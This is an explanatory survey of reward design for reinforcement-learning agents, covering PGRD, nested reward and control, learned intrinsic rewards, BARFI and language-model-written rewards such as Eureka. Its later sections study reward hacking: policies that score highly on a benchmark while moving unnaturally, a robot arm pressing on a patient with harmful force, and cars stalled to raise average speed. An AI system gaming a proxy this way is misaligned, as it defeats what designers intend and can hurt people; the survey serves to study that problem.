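Exhaustive search is still in use. *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026), which uses the framework from *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, searched 312,130 rewards in each of two environments and simulated 300 lives per reward, or about 94 million lives per environment. Improving a single reward step by step takes less computation. Barto (2010) did this for the Boxes and hunger-thirst worlds, starting from a random reward and using each run to calculate which changes would raise the agent's score.

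## Agents that improve their reward while they act

In all of these experiments, the researchers finished searching for a reward before they tested the result. *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) describes a gradient method for the Boxes and hunger-thirst worlds that cut the running time to minutes but still changed the reward only between lives. An agent that redesigns its reward during its only life has to use its own computing time for the search, and any mistakes it makes while searching affect that life.

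In 2010 Sorg and colleagues published Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), the first method they knew of for improving an agent's reward while it acts. PGRD treats planning as a fixed procedure that turns a reward into behaviour, and works backwards through it to find which changes to the agent's reward would increase the designer's.

### How PGRD works

The agent has a model T, which gives the probability T(o′ | o, a) of observing o′ next if it takes action a on observing o. The model may be wrong. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of features:

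R(o, a) = w · φ(o, a)

Here φ is a list of features, such as whether the agent is eating or how long ago it last visited a square, and w is the list of their weights. PGRD itself adjusts only the weights. Each step has four parts.

1. **Plan.** The agent scores each action by looking d steps ahead with its current reward. The recursion starts from Q₀(o, a) = R(o, a), and each further step of depth adds a layer:

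 Q_d(o, a) = R(o, a) + γ Σ_o′ T(o′ | o, a) max_b Q_{d−1}(o′, b)

2. **Act.** The agent picks an action at random, favouring those with high scores, by the soft-max rule:

 μ(a) = exp(τQ_d(o, a)) / Σ_b exp(τQ_d(o, b))

A large τ makes the agent almost certain to choose the best-scoring action. The choice is random so that a small change in the weights produces a small change in behaviour, which gives the policy a gradient.

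3. **Receive the designer's reward, r.** The agent plans with R, but only r affects the direction in which R changes.

4. **Update the weights.**

 g = τ[∇Q_d(o, a) − Σ_b μ(b)∇Q_d(o, b)]

 z ← ξz + g

 w ← w + α(rz − λw)

The symbol ∇ means the derivative with respect to each weight. The list z is a fading record of recent decisions, and ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly it fades. The step size is α, and λ pulls the weights towards zero so that they stay bounded. (The formula for g printed in the 2010 paper lacks the factor μ(b), which Sorg's dissertation supplies.)

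What remains is the gradient of Q, which has almost the same recursion as Q itself:

∇Q_d(o, a) = φ(o, a) + γ Σ_o′ T(o′ | o, a) ∇Q_{d−1}(o′, b*)

Here b* is the action that looks best at o′ with d − 1 steps left, and ∇Q₀ = φ. The agent can compute both recursions together, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of weights. Because the reward is a weighted sum, ∇Q_d(o, a) is the discounted total of each feature that the agent expects to collect if it takes action a and then follows its best plan. So when r arrives, PGRD raises the weights of the features that the agent's recent choices offered more of than the alternatives did.

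For example, suppose that no worm is within range and the recency weight is still zero. Both actions score 0, so the agent picks each with probability 0.5. The plan that starts by going left would collect 0.9 of the recency feature, and the other would collect 0.1. The agent goes left. With τ = 100, the recency entry of g is 100 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 40. If the agent eats a worm five steps later and ξ = 0.9, this decision's contribution to z has decayed to about 24. With α = 0.0003, the decision adds about 0.007 to the recency weight, and from then on the agent slightly prefers places it has not visited lately.

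### What the theorems guarantee

Sorg and colleagues prove that the weights converge under the following assumptions:

- The model is fixed, the world and the agent's memory have finitely many states, and the derivatives of the reward are bounded.
- For any fixed weights, the world and the agent's memory together settle into a single long-run distribution, so the designer's average reward does not depend on where the agent starts.
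- The agent never reaches weights at which its policy has no derivative. Such points can occur where two plans tie, but they make up a vanishingly small part of the space.
- λ is above zero, ξ is below 1, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate: their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite.

With probability 1, w then approaches the stable equilibria of

dw/dt = ∇̃U(w) − λw

U(w) is the designer's long-run average reward, and ∇̃U is an approximation to its gradient that improves as ξ approaches 1. Such an equilibrium is usually a local optimum, so a very different reward might still be better. The theorem also does not cover the experiments, because they used a constant step size and λ = 0, the agent learned its model as it acted in two of the four, and the recency features need a memory with no fixed limit.

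Another theorem says that a suitable reward can offset an arbitrarily poor model. Take any table of scores C(o, a) that would produce good behaviour if the agent chose actions directly by score. Then give an agent with unlimited planning depth this reward:

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ_o′ T(o′ | o, a) max_b C(o′, b)

Planning adds back exactly what the last term subtracts, so the agent's final scores equal C whatever the model predicts. If a model wrongly predicts that walking into a wall leads to a square worth 1, planning with γ = 0.95 adds 0.95 to the score of that action, but the reward for that action is already 0.95 lower. The proof requires a reward table with a separate entry for every pair of observation and action. It shows only that a good table exists, and PGRD may stop at a local optimum without finding it.

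### Adaptation switched on and off

Sorg and colleagues tested PGRD in a version of the nine-square foraging world where moves fail one time in ten and the worm is never more than six steps away. All the agents started with the designer's reward, which was 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise. Some then adapted it, while others kept it because their step size was 0. Both kinds learned the model from experience, so any difference between them came from the reward.

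At every planning depth below 6, agents that adapted their reward did better than agents that planned equally far ahead but kept the designer's reward. At depth 6, the designer's reward was already good enough, and adapting it gained nothing. Each run lasted only 5,000 steps, so the improvement came early enough to be useful within a single lifetime.

The agents' performance depended on the choice of features. One version had a table of 324 weights, one for each pair of observation and action, far too many to search exhaustively. Agents at all planning depths approached the best possible rate of eating with this table. Another version had only four features: the designer's reward, a constant and two measures of recency. Agents that planned three to five steps ahead reached the best rate sooner with these four than with the table. Agents that planned fewer steps ahead levelled off below that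 rate, because a recency reward only encourages the agent to go somewhere new, and the agent has to find the way by planning.

These results make PGRD look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose the best α and ξ for each depth after trying many values, which an agent with only one life could not do.

In the poor-model experiment, the agents had a fixed map with no walls between the corridors. The researchers started from random weights very close to zero, because starting from the designer's reward made the agents explore so badly that they learned little about how to change it. With the 324-entry table, agents at every depth eventually reached the best possible rate, as the theorem suggests they could, but learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. Deeper planners learned more slowly, and the fastest learner was the depth-0 agent, which ignores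 the map.

Planning was more useful when the agent could see the worm only from the same square. The agent's learned model again predicted worms where the agent had found them before. Planning made agents that kept the designer's reward do worse, but it helped agents that adapted a reward with recency features, even though their model was still wrong. The table did not help here because it does not record where the agent has been.

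The researchers also tested agents on Acrobot, this time with a perfect model and 13 weights. An adapting agent that planned six steps ahead did better than one that did not plan, and both did better than agents with the designer's reward.

### Counting the cost of the search

PGRD uses computing time that the agent could have spent planning further ahead. Bratman and colleagues distinguish weak mitigation, which ignores this computing time, from strong mitigation, which counts it.

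There is **weak mitigation** if the best candidate reward, R*, earns a higher expected score than the designer's own reward, R_E:

V(R*) > V(R_E)

For strong mitigation, let A_k be a family of ordinary agents that use R_E, where k stands for settings such as planning depth. Let CA_k be the same agent with an added component, C, that searches for a reward. Both have a budget B, such as a number of milliseconds per decision. There is **strong mitigation** at that budget if

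max score(CA_k), over all k with cost(CA_k) ≤ B

is greater than

max score(A_k), over all k with cost(A_k) ≤ B

Both agents use the best settings that fit the budget. Searching for a better reward uses part of that budget, so the agent that searches usually has to plan less deeply. It outperforms the other agent only if its better reward more than makes up for the shallower planning. The result can change with the budget.

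Bratman and colleagues call their design nested optimal reward and control. It divides the machine into a critic-agent and an actor-agent. At each step, the critic receives the new observation, the state of the actor's program and the designer's reward, and chooses a reward function. The actor then plans and acts to maximise the reward from that function. The critic is a reinforcement learning agent whose actions are reward functions and whose goal is to maximise the designer's reward.

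The simplest critics treat the choice of reward as a bandit problem, in which each candidate reward is like a slot machine and a gambler must find the best machine by playing them. Ordinary bandit methods assume that playing one machine does not affect the others, but here a reward that leads the actor into a bad position gives the next reward a worse start. The immediate payoff is also a poor guide to a reward's long-run worth. An algorithm called AtEase deals with both problems by keeping each reward in place for a while before judging it, and it searches for a suitable length of time. If some finite time is enough to estimate every reward's long-run score, AtEase will very probably come close to the score of the best candidate, after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with that time and the other relevant quantities. AtEase needs a finite list of candidates, but PGRD can act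 as the critic when the reward has continuous weights.

A bandit critic looks for one reward to use everywhere, but a critic can also learn which reward to use in each state. If the actor can observe the whole world and its planning method stays the same, the critic's task is a Markov decision process, meaning that the current state contains everything needed to predict what follows. The critic can then use standard Q-learning.

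### Results at equal computing time

Bratman and colleagues compared the two designs at equal computing time per decision. Most of their actors used UCT, a planner that samples simulated futures and concentrates on the actions with the best results so far.

| Task and actor | When the nested agent did better |
|---|---|
| Small foraging world, exhaustive planning to a fixed depth | Below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision |
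| Larger foraging world with pits, UCT with a correct model | Below about 8 milliseconds |
| The same world, UCT with a learned model | At all settings tested |
| Foraging with dark rooms, UCT with a given but faulty model | Below about 2 milliseconds, with PGRD as critic |
| The same world, UCT with a learned but faulty model | At all settings tested |
| Taxi, sampling planner with a correct model | Below about 4 milliseconds, with a Q-learning critic |

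In the small foraging world, an ordinary agent that plans 11 steps ahead already acts optimally, so at that depth or beyond the critic takes time without improving behaviour. At shallower depths, part of the nested agent's advantage may come from one of its reward features, the distance to the food, which hints at the solution. The UCT foraging experiments did not use that feature and still showed strong mitigation. When the agents had to learn their models, the critic also helped by rewarding exploration, which made the models improve faster.

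In the Taxi task, the agent collects a passenger and drives them to a destination. The Q-learning critic had 36 rewards to choose from, most of them for getting the agent or the passenger to a particular place. It learned to use them as a series of subgoals, each within reach of a planner that could not have found the whole route. AtEase did badly because none of the 36 rewards is much use throughout a journey. The Q-learning critic also did badly when the actor had to learn its model, probably because the actor's response to each reward kept changing.

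The largest test was the board game Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions on its standard 64-square board. The agent played against a fixed UCT opponent and scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. PGRD learned a weight for each square, which rewarded the actor for holding some squares and penalised it for holding others. At the largest settings, the nested agent needed nearly twice as long per move as an ordinary agent that looked equally far ahead and took as many samples. When both agents had the same time per move, the nested agent still scored higher, on both the standard board and a smaller one, because its learned reward let it play better with fewer and shallower samples.

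This is good evidence that the search can be worth its computing time. But the nested agent adjusted its weights over 30,000 games against the same opponent, while the ordinary planner learned nothing from one game to the next. Some of the advantage may therefore come from learning in general rather than from learning a reward, and an agent that learned something other than a reward would be a fairer comparison.

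An alternative to changing the reward is to use an evaluation function, as chess programs have long done, to estimate how good the position is at the end of each imagined line of play. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) prove that every such function has an equivalent potential-based reward, so a general reward can do everything an evaluation function can. They also extend PGRD to UCT, but their gradient is approximate because it ignores the reward's effect on which futures UCT samples.

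Sorg's dissertation compares a learned reward with a learned evaluation function in Othello, each with one weight per square. When agents looked 2 moves ahead, the learned reward was no better than an evaluation function. At 16 moves, it beat every evaluation function tested. At 32 moves, the best of each were statistically indistinguishable, perhaps because 100 samples per move were too few for such long lines of play.

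Later work has made choosing a reward more efficient for neural-network learners. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) applies the bandit idea to simulated robots. It trains a separate policy for each candidate reward, so that training on one candidate cannot give another a bad starting point, and uses the task reward to decide which policy to train next. With the same amount of simulated experience, ORSO's rewards performed 56 percent better on average than those from methods that train every candidate for equally long. A proof limits how much performance ORSO can lose while choosing, but it assumes that the best candidate is ahead at every stage of training, so it does not cover cases where another reward does well early and then stalls.

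*Reward Engine* (2026) uses a reward to choose among candidate pieces of work by tool-using AI agents. On two benchmarks, this scored 1.11 and 0.50 points more than always returning the revised version, but both margins of error include zero. The comparison does not count the computation used to generate the candidates, and nobody has yet compared the method with simpler ones that use the same amount of computation.

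### Teams

The same method works for agents that share an objective. In *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, Liu, Singh and colleagues gave each member of a two-agent team its own UCT planner and PGRD critic, and the agents did not communicate. These teams did better than teams in which both agents used the designer's reward, at every time limit tested.

In one task, a team of two agents had to gather food and keep a shelter repaired. One agent usually learned to value places it had not visited lately, which made it better at finding food. The other learned to give almost no weight to how recently it had visited a place, and stayed by the shelter. In a hunting task with no separate roles, the two agents learned similar rewards, and the team did even better when they had to share a single learned reward.

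### Choosing goals or searching for a policy

Mathematically, PGRD is a form of policy search. At depth 0, the agent's score for each action is just its reward, and PGRD is identical to OLPOMDP, a policy-gradient method that Peter Bartlett and Jonathan Baxter published in 2000. At greater depths, the weights also determine a policy, and PGRD adjusts them in whatever direction seems to raise the designer's reward. Zheng and colleagues note that PGRD learns only the reward and keeps the planner fixed. Their neural-network method extends the idea to agents that learn their policies. In PGRD, the agent designs its own reward only in a limited sense, because the designer decides which features the reward can contain and what counts as success.

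Learning a reward and learning a policy still lead to different behaviour when the world changes. If the walls of the foraging world moved and the agent updated its map, an agent that planned with a recency reward would search the new corridors at once, but one that followed a stored policy would keep taking the old routes. Describing the recency reward as a goal is therefore informative.

Describing the table learned with the faulty map in the same way would be misleading, because its entries compensate for particular errors in that map. If someone later gave the agent a correct map, these corrections would be wrong, and the agent might do worse.

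Sorg argues that searching over rewards is as general as searching over agents directly, because a flexible enough reward can produce any policy. The case for designing rewards then depends on whether good rewards are easier to find than good policies. The depth-0 agents test this directly because they do ordinary policy search. Planning with a learned reward beat them when the model was correct. The depth-0 agents learned fastest when the model's map lacked walls, but fell behind again when the worm was hidden. A learned reward is the better choice when planning helps, which it sometimes does even with a faulty model.

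PGRD's own exploration is close to random. PGRD is itself a limited agent that maximises the designer's reward, so Sorg asks whether it would also benefit from a specially designed reward, but leaves the question open.

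## Neural networks and language models as reward designers

PGRD differentiates through a planner, which most deep reinforcement learning agents do not have. In 2018, Zheng and colleagues showed how to differentiate through a policy-gradient update instead. Later researchers extended the outer loop to whole lifetimes of learning, and then used language models to write rewards as computer code.

### The gradient through a policy update

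Zheng and colleagues' agent has two networks. The policy network, with weights θ, gives the probability π_θ(a | s) of taking action a in state s. The reward network, with weights η, gives a bonus b_η(s, a), which the agent adds to the given reward. Both networks change after each episode. For a single step t of the episode, the updates are:

1. **Update the policy.**

 θ′ = θ + α G⁺ ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

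G⁺ is the return from step t onwards, computed from the given reward plus λ times the bonus, and α is a step size. An action becomes more likely if a high combined return followed it.

2. **Update the reward.**

 η′ = η + β (∇_θ′ J)(∇_η θ′)

 J is the expected return on the given reward alone, and β is another step size.

The reward update uses the chain rule. Changing η has no direct effect on J, because the bonus does not count towards the given return. It does change the new policy weights θ′, and the new policy then earns a different given return. Only the bonus part of G⁺ depends on η, so differentiating the policy update gives

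∇_η θ′ = αλ ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) Σ_{i≥t} γ^(i−t) ∇_η b_η(s_i, a_i)

The effect of θ′ on J is an ordinary policy gradient, which the agent estimates from the episode it has just played:

∇_θ′ J ≈ G ∇_θ′ π_θ′(a_t | s_t) / π_θ(a_t | s_t)

Here G is the return from step t, counting only the given reward. Dividing by the old policy's probability corrects for the old policy having chosen the action, which avoids running a second episode with the new policy.

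For example, suppose a policy has one weight and currently goes left or right with equal probability. The agent goes right and earns a given return of 1. With α = 0.1 and λ = 1, each extra unit of bonus for going right would have raised θ′ by 0.05. Each unit of θ′ raises J by about 0.5, so each extra unit of bonus would have raised J by about 0.025. The reward network therefore increases its bonus for going right. If the given return had been −1, the network would have reduced the bonus.

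If the agent never finds any of the given reward, G stays at 0 and this update does not change η. ExploRS, a method in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, is meant for tasks with sparse rewards and combines a learned reward with bonuses for exploring.

Zheng and colleagues added their reward network to A2C, a standard policy-gradient agent, and tested it on 15 Atari video games with the change in game score as the given reward. The agent with the learned bonus beat plain A2C on all 15, and beat A2C with a small constant bonus for staying alive on 13. But the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of two extra settings for each game and reported the best, while plain A2C kept its default settings. Some of the gain may therefore come from tuning.

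A test on five simulated robots avoids this problem because the researchers used the same settings for every robot. The given reward arrived only once every 20 steps, which made it harder to learn from. The learned bonus improved performance on four robots and worsened it on the fifth, which had four legs.

In another version of this test, the policy learned from the bonus alone. It did about as well as with both rewards on three robots, worse on one and better on another. The given reward affected these agents' behaviour only by training the reward network.

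### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

An agent that explores may get less reward in the current episode but more in later ones, so a method that evaluates a bonus by the current episode's return will tend to discourage exploration. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, returned to the measure Singh and colleagues had used, the total given reward over a whole lifetime. Each lifetime begins with a random policy and a randomly drawn task, and can last hundreds of episodes. Only the reward network carries over from one lifetime to the next.

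The reward network is recurrent, so it keeps a running memory of the lifetime so far and can reward the agent for visiting a place the first time but not the tenth. A lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through. The researchers therefore differentiate through only a few at a time, and train another network to predict how much given reward the rest of the lifetime will bring.

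One of the grid worlds contains three objects, whose values stay fixed within a lifetime but differ between lifetimes. Object A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward leads the agent to visit A and C in the first few episodes and then return to whichever was worth more, while penalising B throughout. The policy has no memory of earlier episodes, so the agent can use what it found in them only because the learned reward changes.

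In another version, the values of A and C swap every 250 episodes. The learned reward turns negative a few episodes before each swap, which makes the agent's choices more random and helps it adapt to the swap. In a third world, the agent has to fetch a key before it can open any box. Agents trained on the given reward never learned to open one, while agents trained on the learned reward came close to the best strategy.

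These comparisons give the learned reward an advantage, because the researchers had trained it over many lifetimes of similar tasks, while the agents with the given reward started with no training. RL² is a fairer comparison because it also trains over many lifetimes, though it trains a recurrent policy instead of a reward. It did better than the learned reward on new tasks with the same controls, because its policy could navigate from the first episode.

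The learned reward did better than RL² when the agent changed. In separate tests, Zheng and colleagues reversed the controls (left became right and up became down), added four diagonal moves, and replaced the policy-gradient learner with Q-learning. The reward remained useful in all three cases because it depends on what happens to the agent's state, not on which action the agent chose. RL² did badly with reversed controls, and an agent with extra actions or a different learning algorithm cannot use its policy at all. This is stronger evidence than Sorg had that rewards transfer better than policies, although it comes from small grid worlds in which only the controls and the learner changed.

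### Hints that may be wrong

A designer who knows something about how to do a task can add it to the reward as a hint, but a poor hint can mislead the agent. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, use the outer loop to decide how much weight to give such hints. The designer supplies a primary reward r_p, which defines the task, and an auxiliary reward r_aux, which contains the hints. The agent reward is a blend:

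R(s, a) = f(s, a) + u(s) r_p(s, a) + v(s) r_aux(s, a)

The method, called BARFI, learns f, u and v. It can ignore the hints in some states by setting v to 0 there, or reverse them by making v negative.

The inner learner trains on R until its policy stops changing. The outer loop then adjusts R to increase

J − cγ

where J is the resulting policy's return on r_p, γ is the inner learner's discount factor, which the outer loop also chooses, and c sets the size of the penalty. A low γ makes the learner short-sighted. If its policy still does well, R must be rewarding good actions promptly, so the penalty favours rewards that are easy to learn from.

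Zheng and colleagues' methods work backwards through one or more policy updates. BARFI needs only the end point of learning, where the average policy update Δ is zero. If the parameters φ of the reward change slightly, the policy weights θ must shift by just enough to bring Δ back to zero:

dθ/dφ = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ ∂Δ/∂φ

The inverse is impractical to compute for a large network, so BARFI approximates it.

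Gupta and colleagues tested the method on two standard control tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps. In MountainCar, it has to rock a weak car back and forth to get out of a valley. The good hints rewarded the agent for copying a known good strategy. The misleading hints in CartPole rewarded it for copying a bad strategy, and the partly misleading ones in MountainCar rewarded high speed.

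| Way of combining the rewards | CartPole, good hints | CartPole, misleading hints | MountainCar, good hints | MountainCar, partly misleading hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adding them together | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-style shaping | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI lost very little performance when the hints were good and avoided a collapse when they were bad. In a grid world that gave 100 points for reaching the goal and a misleading 50 for entering the centre square, BARFI learned to penalise the agent for entering that square. It also coped with a badly scaled hint. When Gupta and colleagues quadrupled the penalty for using force on a simulated running robot, only agents using BARFI or a close variant still learned to run.

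The surprising shaping results are consistent with the guarantee from Ng and colleagues, which covers only potentials that depend on the state alone. The CartPole hints depend on the action. From any step onwards, the shaping bonuses add up to minus the hint for the current action, so good hints push the agent away from good actions and bad hints push it away from bad ones. Gupta and colleagues also prove that ordinary shaping leaves policy-gradient updates unchanged on average and can make them noisier, which adds to Wiewiora's result for Q-learning.

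Gupta and colleagues define misspecification narrowly. They call hints misspecified if the best policy for r_p + r_aux may not be the best for r_p alone. BARFI therefore handles wrong hints combined with a correct primary reward. If the primary reward is wrong, the method can remove a useful correction. For example, suppose the primary reward in CoastRunners is the game score, and a designer adds a hint that rewards progress round the course. The boat would score fewer points by following the hint, so BARFI would learn to discount it.

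### Rewards written as code

In all of these methods, a person chooses the form of the reward and the outer loop fills in the numbers. A language model can write the whole reward function as a program, starting from a description of the task. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built the system that most later work starts from. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
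2. A standard learner trains a policy on each one.
3. The benchmark's own measure of success picks the best policy, and with it the best reward.
4. GPT-4 receives that reward's code, with figures showing how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions.

Eureka repeats this for five rounds and runs the whole search five times, so it can try 400 rewards for one task. When GPT-4 received only the success measure, without the figures on each term, the average normalised score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

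Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks, 20 of which involve a pair of robotic hands. They compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who built each task. Eureka's rewards did at least as well on 24 of the 29 tasks, and improved the normalised score by 52 percent on average. The learner's settings favoured the human rewards, because the benchmarks' developers had tuned the settings and rewards to work well together. On the other hand, Eureka selected its rewards by the same measure that Ma and colleagues then used for the comparison.

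More recent systems mostly change how the search uses earlier attempts. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges them in a tree, so the search can go back and develop an earlier reward. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of the five best rewards and gives the language model three sets of instructions: to try something new, to stabilise the best reward so far, or to combine two good ones. Its search begins mostly with new ideas and ends with refinements.

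Chang and colleagues compared these systems on six robot tasks from the IsaacGym simulator, using the same language model for all of them. Each task's performance measure served as the selection score. They scaled the results so that training on a bare success signal scores 0 and training on the human-written reward scores 1. Eureka averaged 1.46, *RF-Agent* 2.15 and R²E 2.49. R²E also had the highest average success rate on all eight two-handed tasks they tried.

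One task, in which a robot arm has to open a cabinet, accounts for more than half of R²E's total on the IsaacGym tasks. The human reward scores only 0.12 on it and R²E scores 1.00, which gives R²E a normalised score of about 8. Without that task, R²E's average is about 1.36 and Eureka's is about 1.13. Rewards from language models still beat human ones on most of these tasks, but usually by a much smaller margin than in the headline figures.

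*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, is the broadest comparison so far. They rebuilt six published methods in one framework and ran them on 21 simulated robot tasks, with the language model Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Five methods trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth trained far fewer. REvolve, which breeds several separate populations of rewards, did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and no other method was consistently ahead. Chang and colleagues had ranked *RF-Agent* above REvolve, so the ranking seems to depend a good deal on the tasks and the set-up.

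The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices and found that only four clearly helped. All four were simple, such as giving the language model a summary of the results, or keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward instead of the last version. When they limited Eureka to 16 rewards per task, writing all 16 at once did as well as revising them over several rounds on most of the ten tasks tested. Revision helped on three of the harder tasks.

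The researchers combined simple choices into two methods, ERA-S and ERA-U, which ranked first and second overall, even when the tasks used for development were excluded. ERA-S selects rewards by the benchmark's success signal or, where there is none, by its hand-written reward. ERA-U uses neither. Claude Opus 5 instead looks at 20 still frames of each policy's behaviour and rates how fully the policy completed the task. On the four main development tasks, ERA-U's success rate was 0.21 higher than that of the method it was based on. The researchers compared reward-design methods only with one another, so the results do not show how far ERA-S or ERA-U outperforms a human-written reward.

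In a separate test, they measured how closely each search's best reward resembled the benchmark's hand-written one. In most cases the resemblance did not grow from round to round, and rewards closer to the hand-written one did not produce better policies. These results are what one would expect from the optimal reward problem.

Nearly all of this work is on simulated robots. *EvoNav* (2026) applies reward design to robot navigation, and saves computation by screening rewards with easily calculated correlation scores before training policies on the ones that remain. Eureka is now a baseline for other methods. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) runs a small version of Eureka with GPT-6 Astra, using two rounds of two rewards each.

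### Trusting the selection score

All of these outer loops inherit any fault in their selection score, which for most of the language-model systems is a benchmark's success measure. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such a measure may not match what people want. When they let a person describe what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, Eureka produced a slightly slower but steadier gait. In a test with 20 people, a large majority preferred it to the gait Eureka had selected by score.

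*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checked its benchmark scores by having two of its authors rate 257 video clips of trained policies. Their ratings of how fully the robot had completed its task had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on simple manipulation tasks, but only 0.26 for a humanoid robot that was supposed to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than three quarters of the target reward, and the raters judged all nine to be moving unnaturally. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much. The rating study was small and its raters came from the research team, but the hand-written policies show directly that the benchmark's reward does not require walking.

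A policy can also score well while causing harm. In one task, a robot arm has to scratch a patient's itch. A policy that did well on the benchmark's reward pressed on the patient's arm at one point with a force of over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Replacing the score with a model's judgement creates other errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5's ratings of the best policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. This makes the ratings least reliable when the search compares good policies. Some camera angles also hid the part of the scene that mattered, and the model rated those clips anyway. The researchers noticed this only when they watched the clips.

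Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, design rewards without using trained policies. They work on pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway driving, where trying out bad policies would be dangerous or expensive. Asking a language model to write the reward directly often worked poorly. The reward often matched the true objective no better when the model was given an extremely detailed description of that objective than when it was given none. In their method, language models instead propose a few measurable features, such as the share of the population in a critical condition. The features are then weighted using made-up pairs of outcomes, based on which outcome in each pair is judged better.

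The resulting rewards ranked behaviour much more like the true objective did. But the answers about which outcome was better came from either the true objective or a language model with a written specification, not from people. These answers play the same role as a selection score, and if they are wrong, the weights will be wrong too. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, the AI agent builds the evaluator itself before its Eureka-style search begins, so a mistake in the evaluator would affect every reward the search selects.

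## When the given objective is wrong

An agent that maximises a misspecified reward can learn successfully and still not do what its designer wanted, as the CoastRunners boat did. Researchers often call such a reward a proxy, because it stands in for a true objective that is harder to measure. The harm a proxy does depends partly on how capable the learner is. A weak learner may never find the behaviour that the proxy wrongly rewards, and a method that improves the learner's reward may help it find that behaviour.

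### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π on one reward, and J₂(π) its expected return on another. In a given environment, the two rewards are *hackable* relative to a set of policies Π if Π contains two policies, π and π′, for which

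J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable with respect to the true reward if the set of policies Π contains two policies, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy return J₁ but lowers the true return J₂. If Π contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. The definition does not require π′ to be the best policy for the proxy, because training often stops before reaching that policy.

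Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The table lists the values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The proxy never ranks one room above two. |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms together. |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one, on both rewards. |
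| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen, which is worth more than both. |

So a designer can sometimes leave things out safely, but small changes in the numbers decide whether it is safe. If the agent may also choose at random, almost no proxy is unhackable. Suppose two rewards are unhackable over all policies, and neither treats all policies as equally good. Take a policy that is best on both rewards and one that is worst on both. Let π_λ be the policy that chooses between them at random at the start, following the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Any policy π has the same return as some π_α on the proxy and some π_β on the true reward. If α is smaller than β, then any π_λ with λ between them does better than π on the proxy and worse on the true reward, so the pair is hackable, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument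 works in reverse if α is larger. So α equals β for every π, which means that the rewards rank all policies identically.

This argument works only if policies can remember the coin toss, but Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that depend only on the current state.

The standard is very strict because one small disagreement about two policies that no learner would ever try makes a proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the definition's practical implications. But the definition is relative to the policy set Π, and a bounded agent can reach only some policies. Adding policies to Π can make an unhackable proxy hackable, but never the reverse. A reward that is safe for a weak learner can therefore be unsafe for a stronger one that can reach more policies.

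### Stronger learners, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens as learners become more capable. They wrote nine proxies for four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and scored the agents by the true reward.

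| Task | What was wrong with the proxy | Effect on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Sudden fall |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No fall |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Sudden fall |
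| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No fall |
| Insulin | Health risk only, cost of treatment left out | Fall, but not sudden |

Raising average speed can make the average commute longer, even though the two goals sound the same. On a motorway with a slip road, small networks rewarded for average speed drove the car they controlled onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. Average speed rose because most of the cars were already on the motorway and no longer had to slow down, but average commute time also rose because the passengers in the stopped car never arrived.

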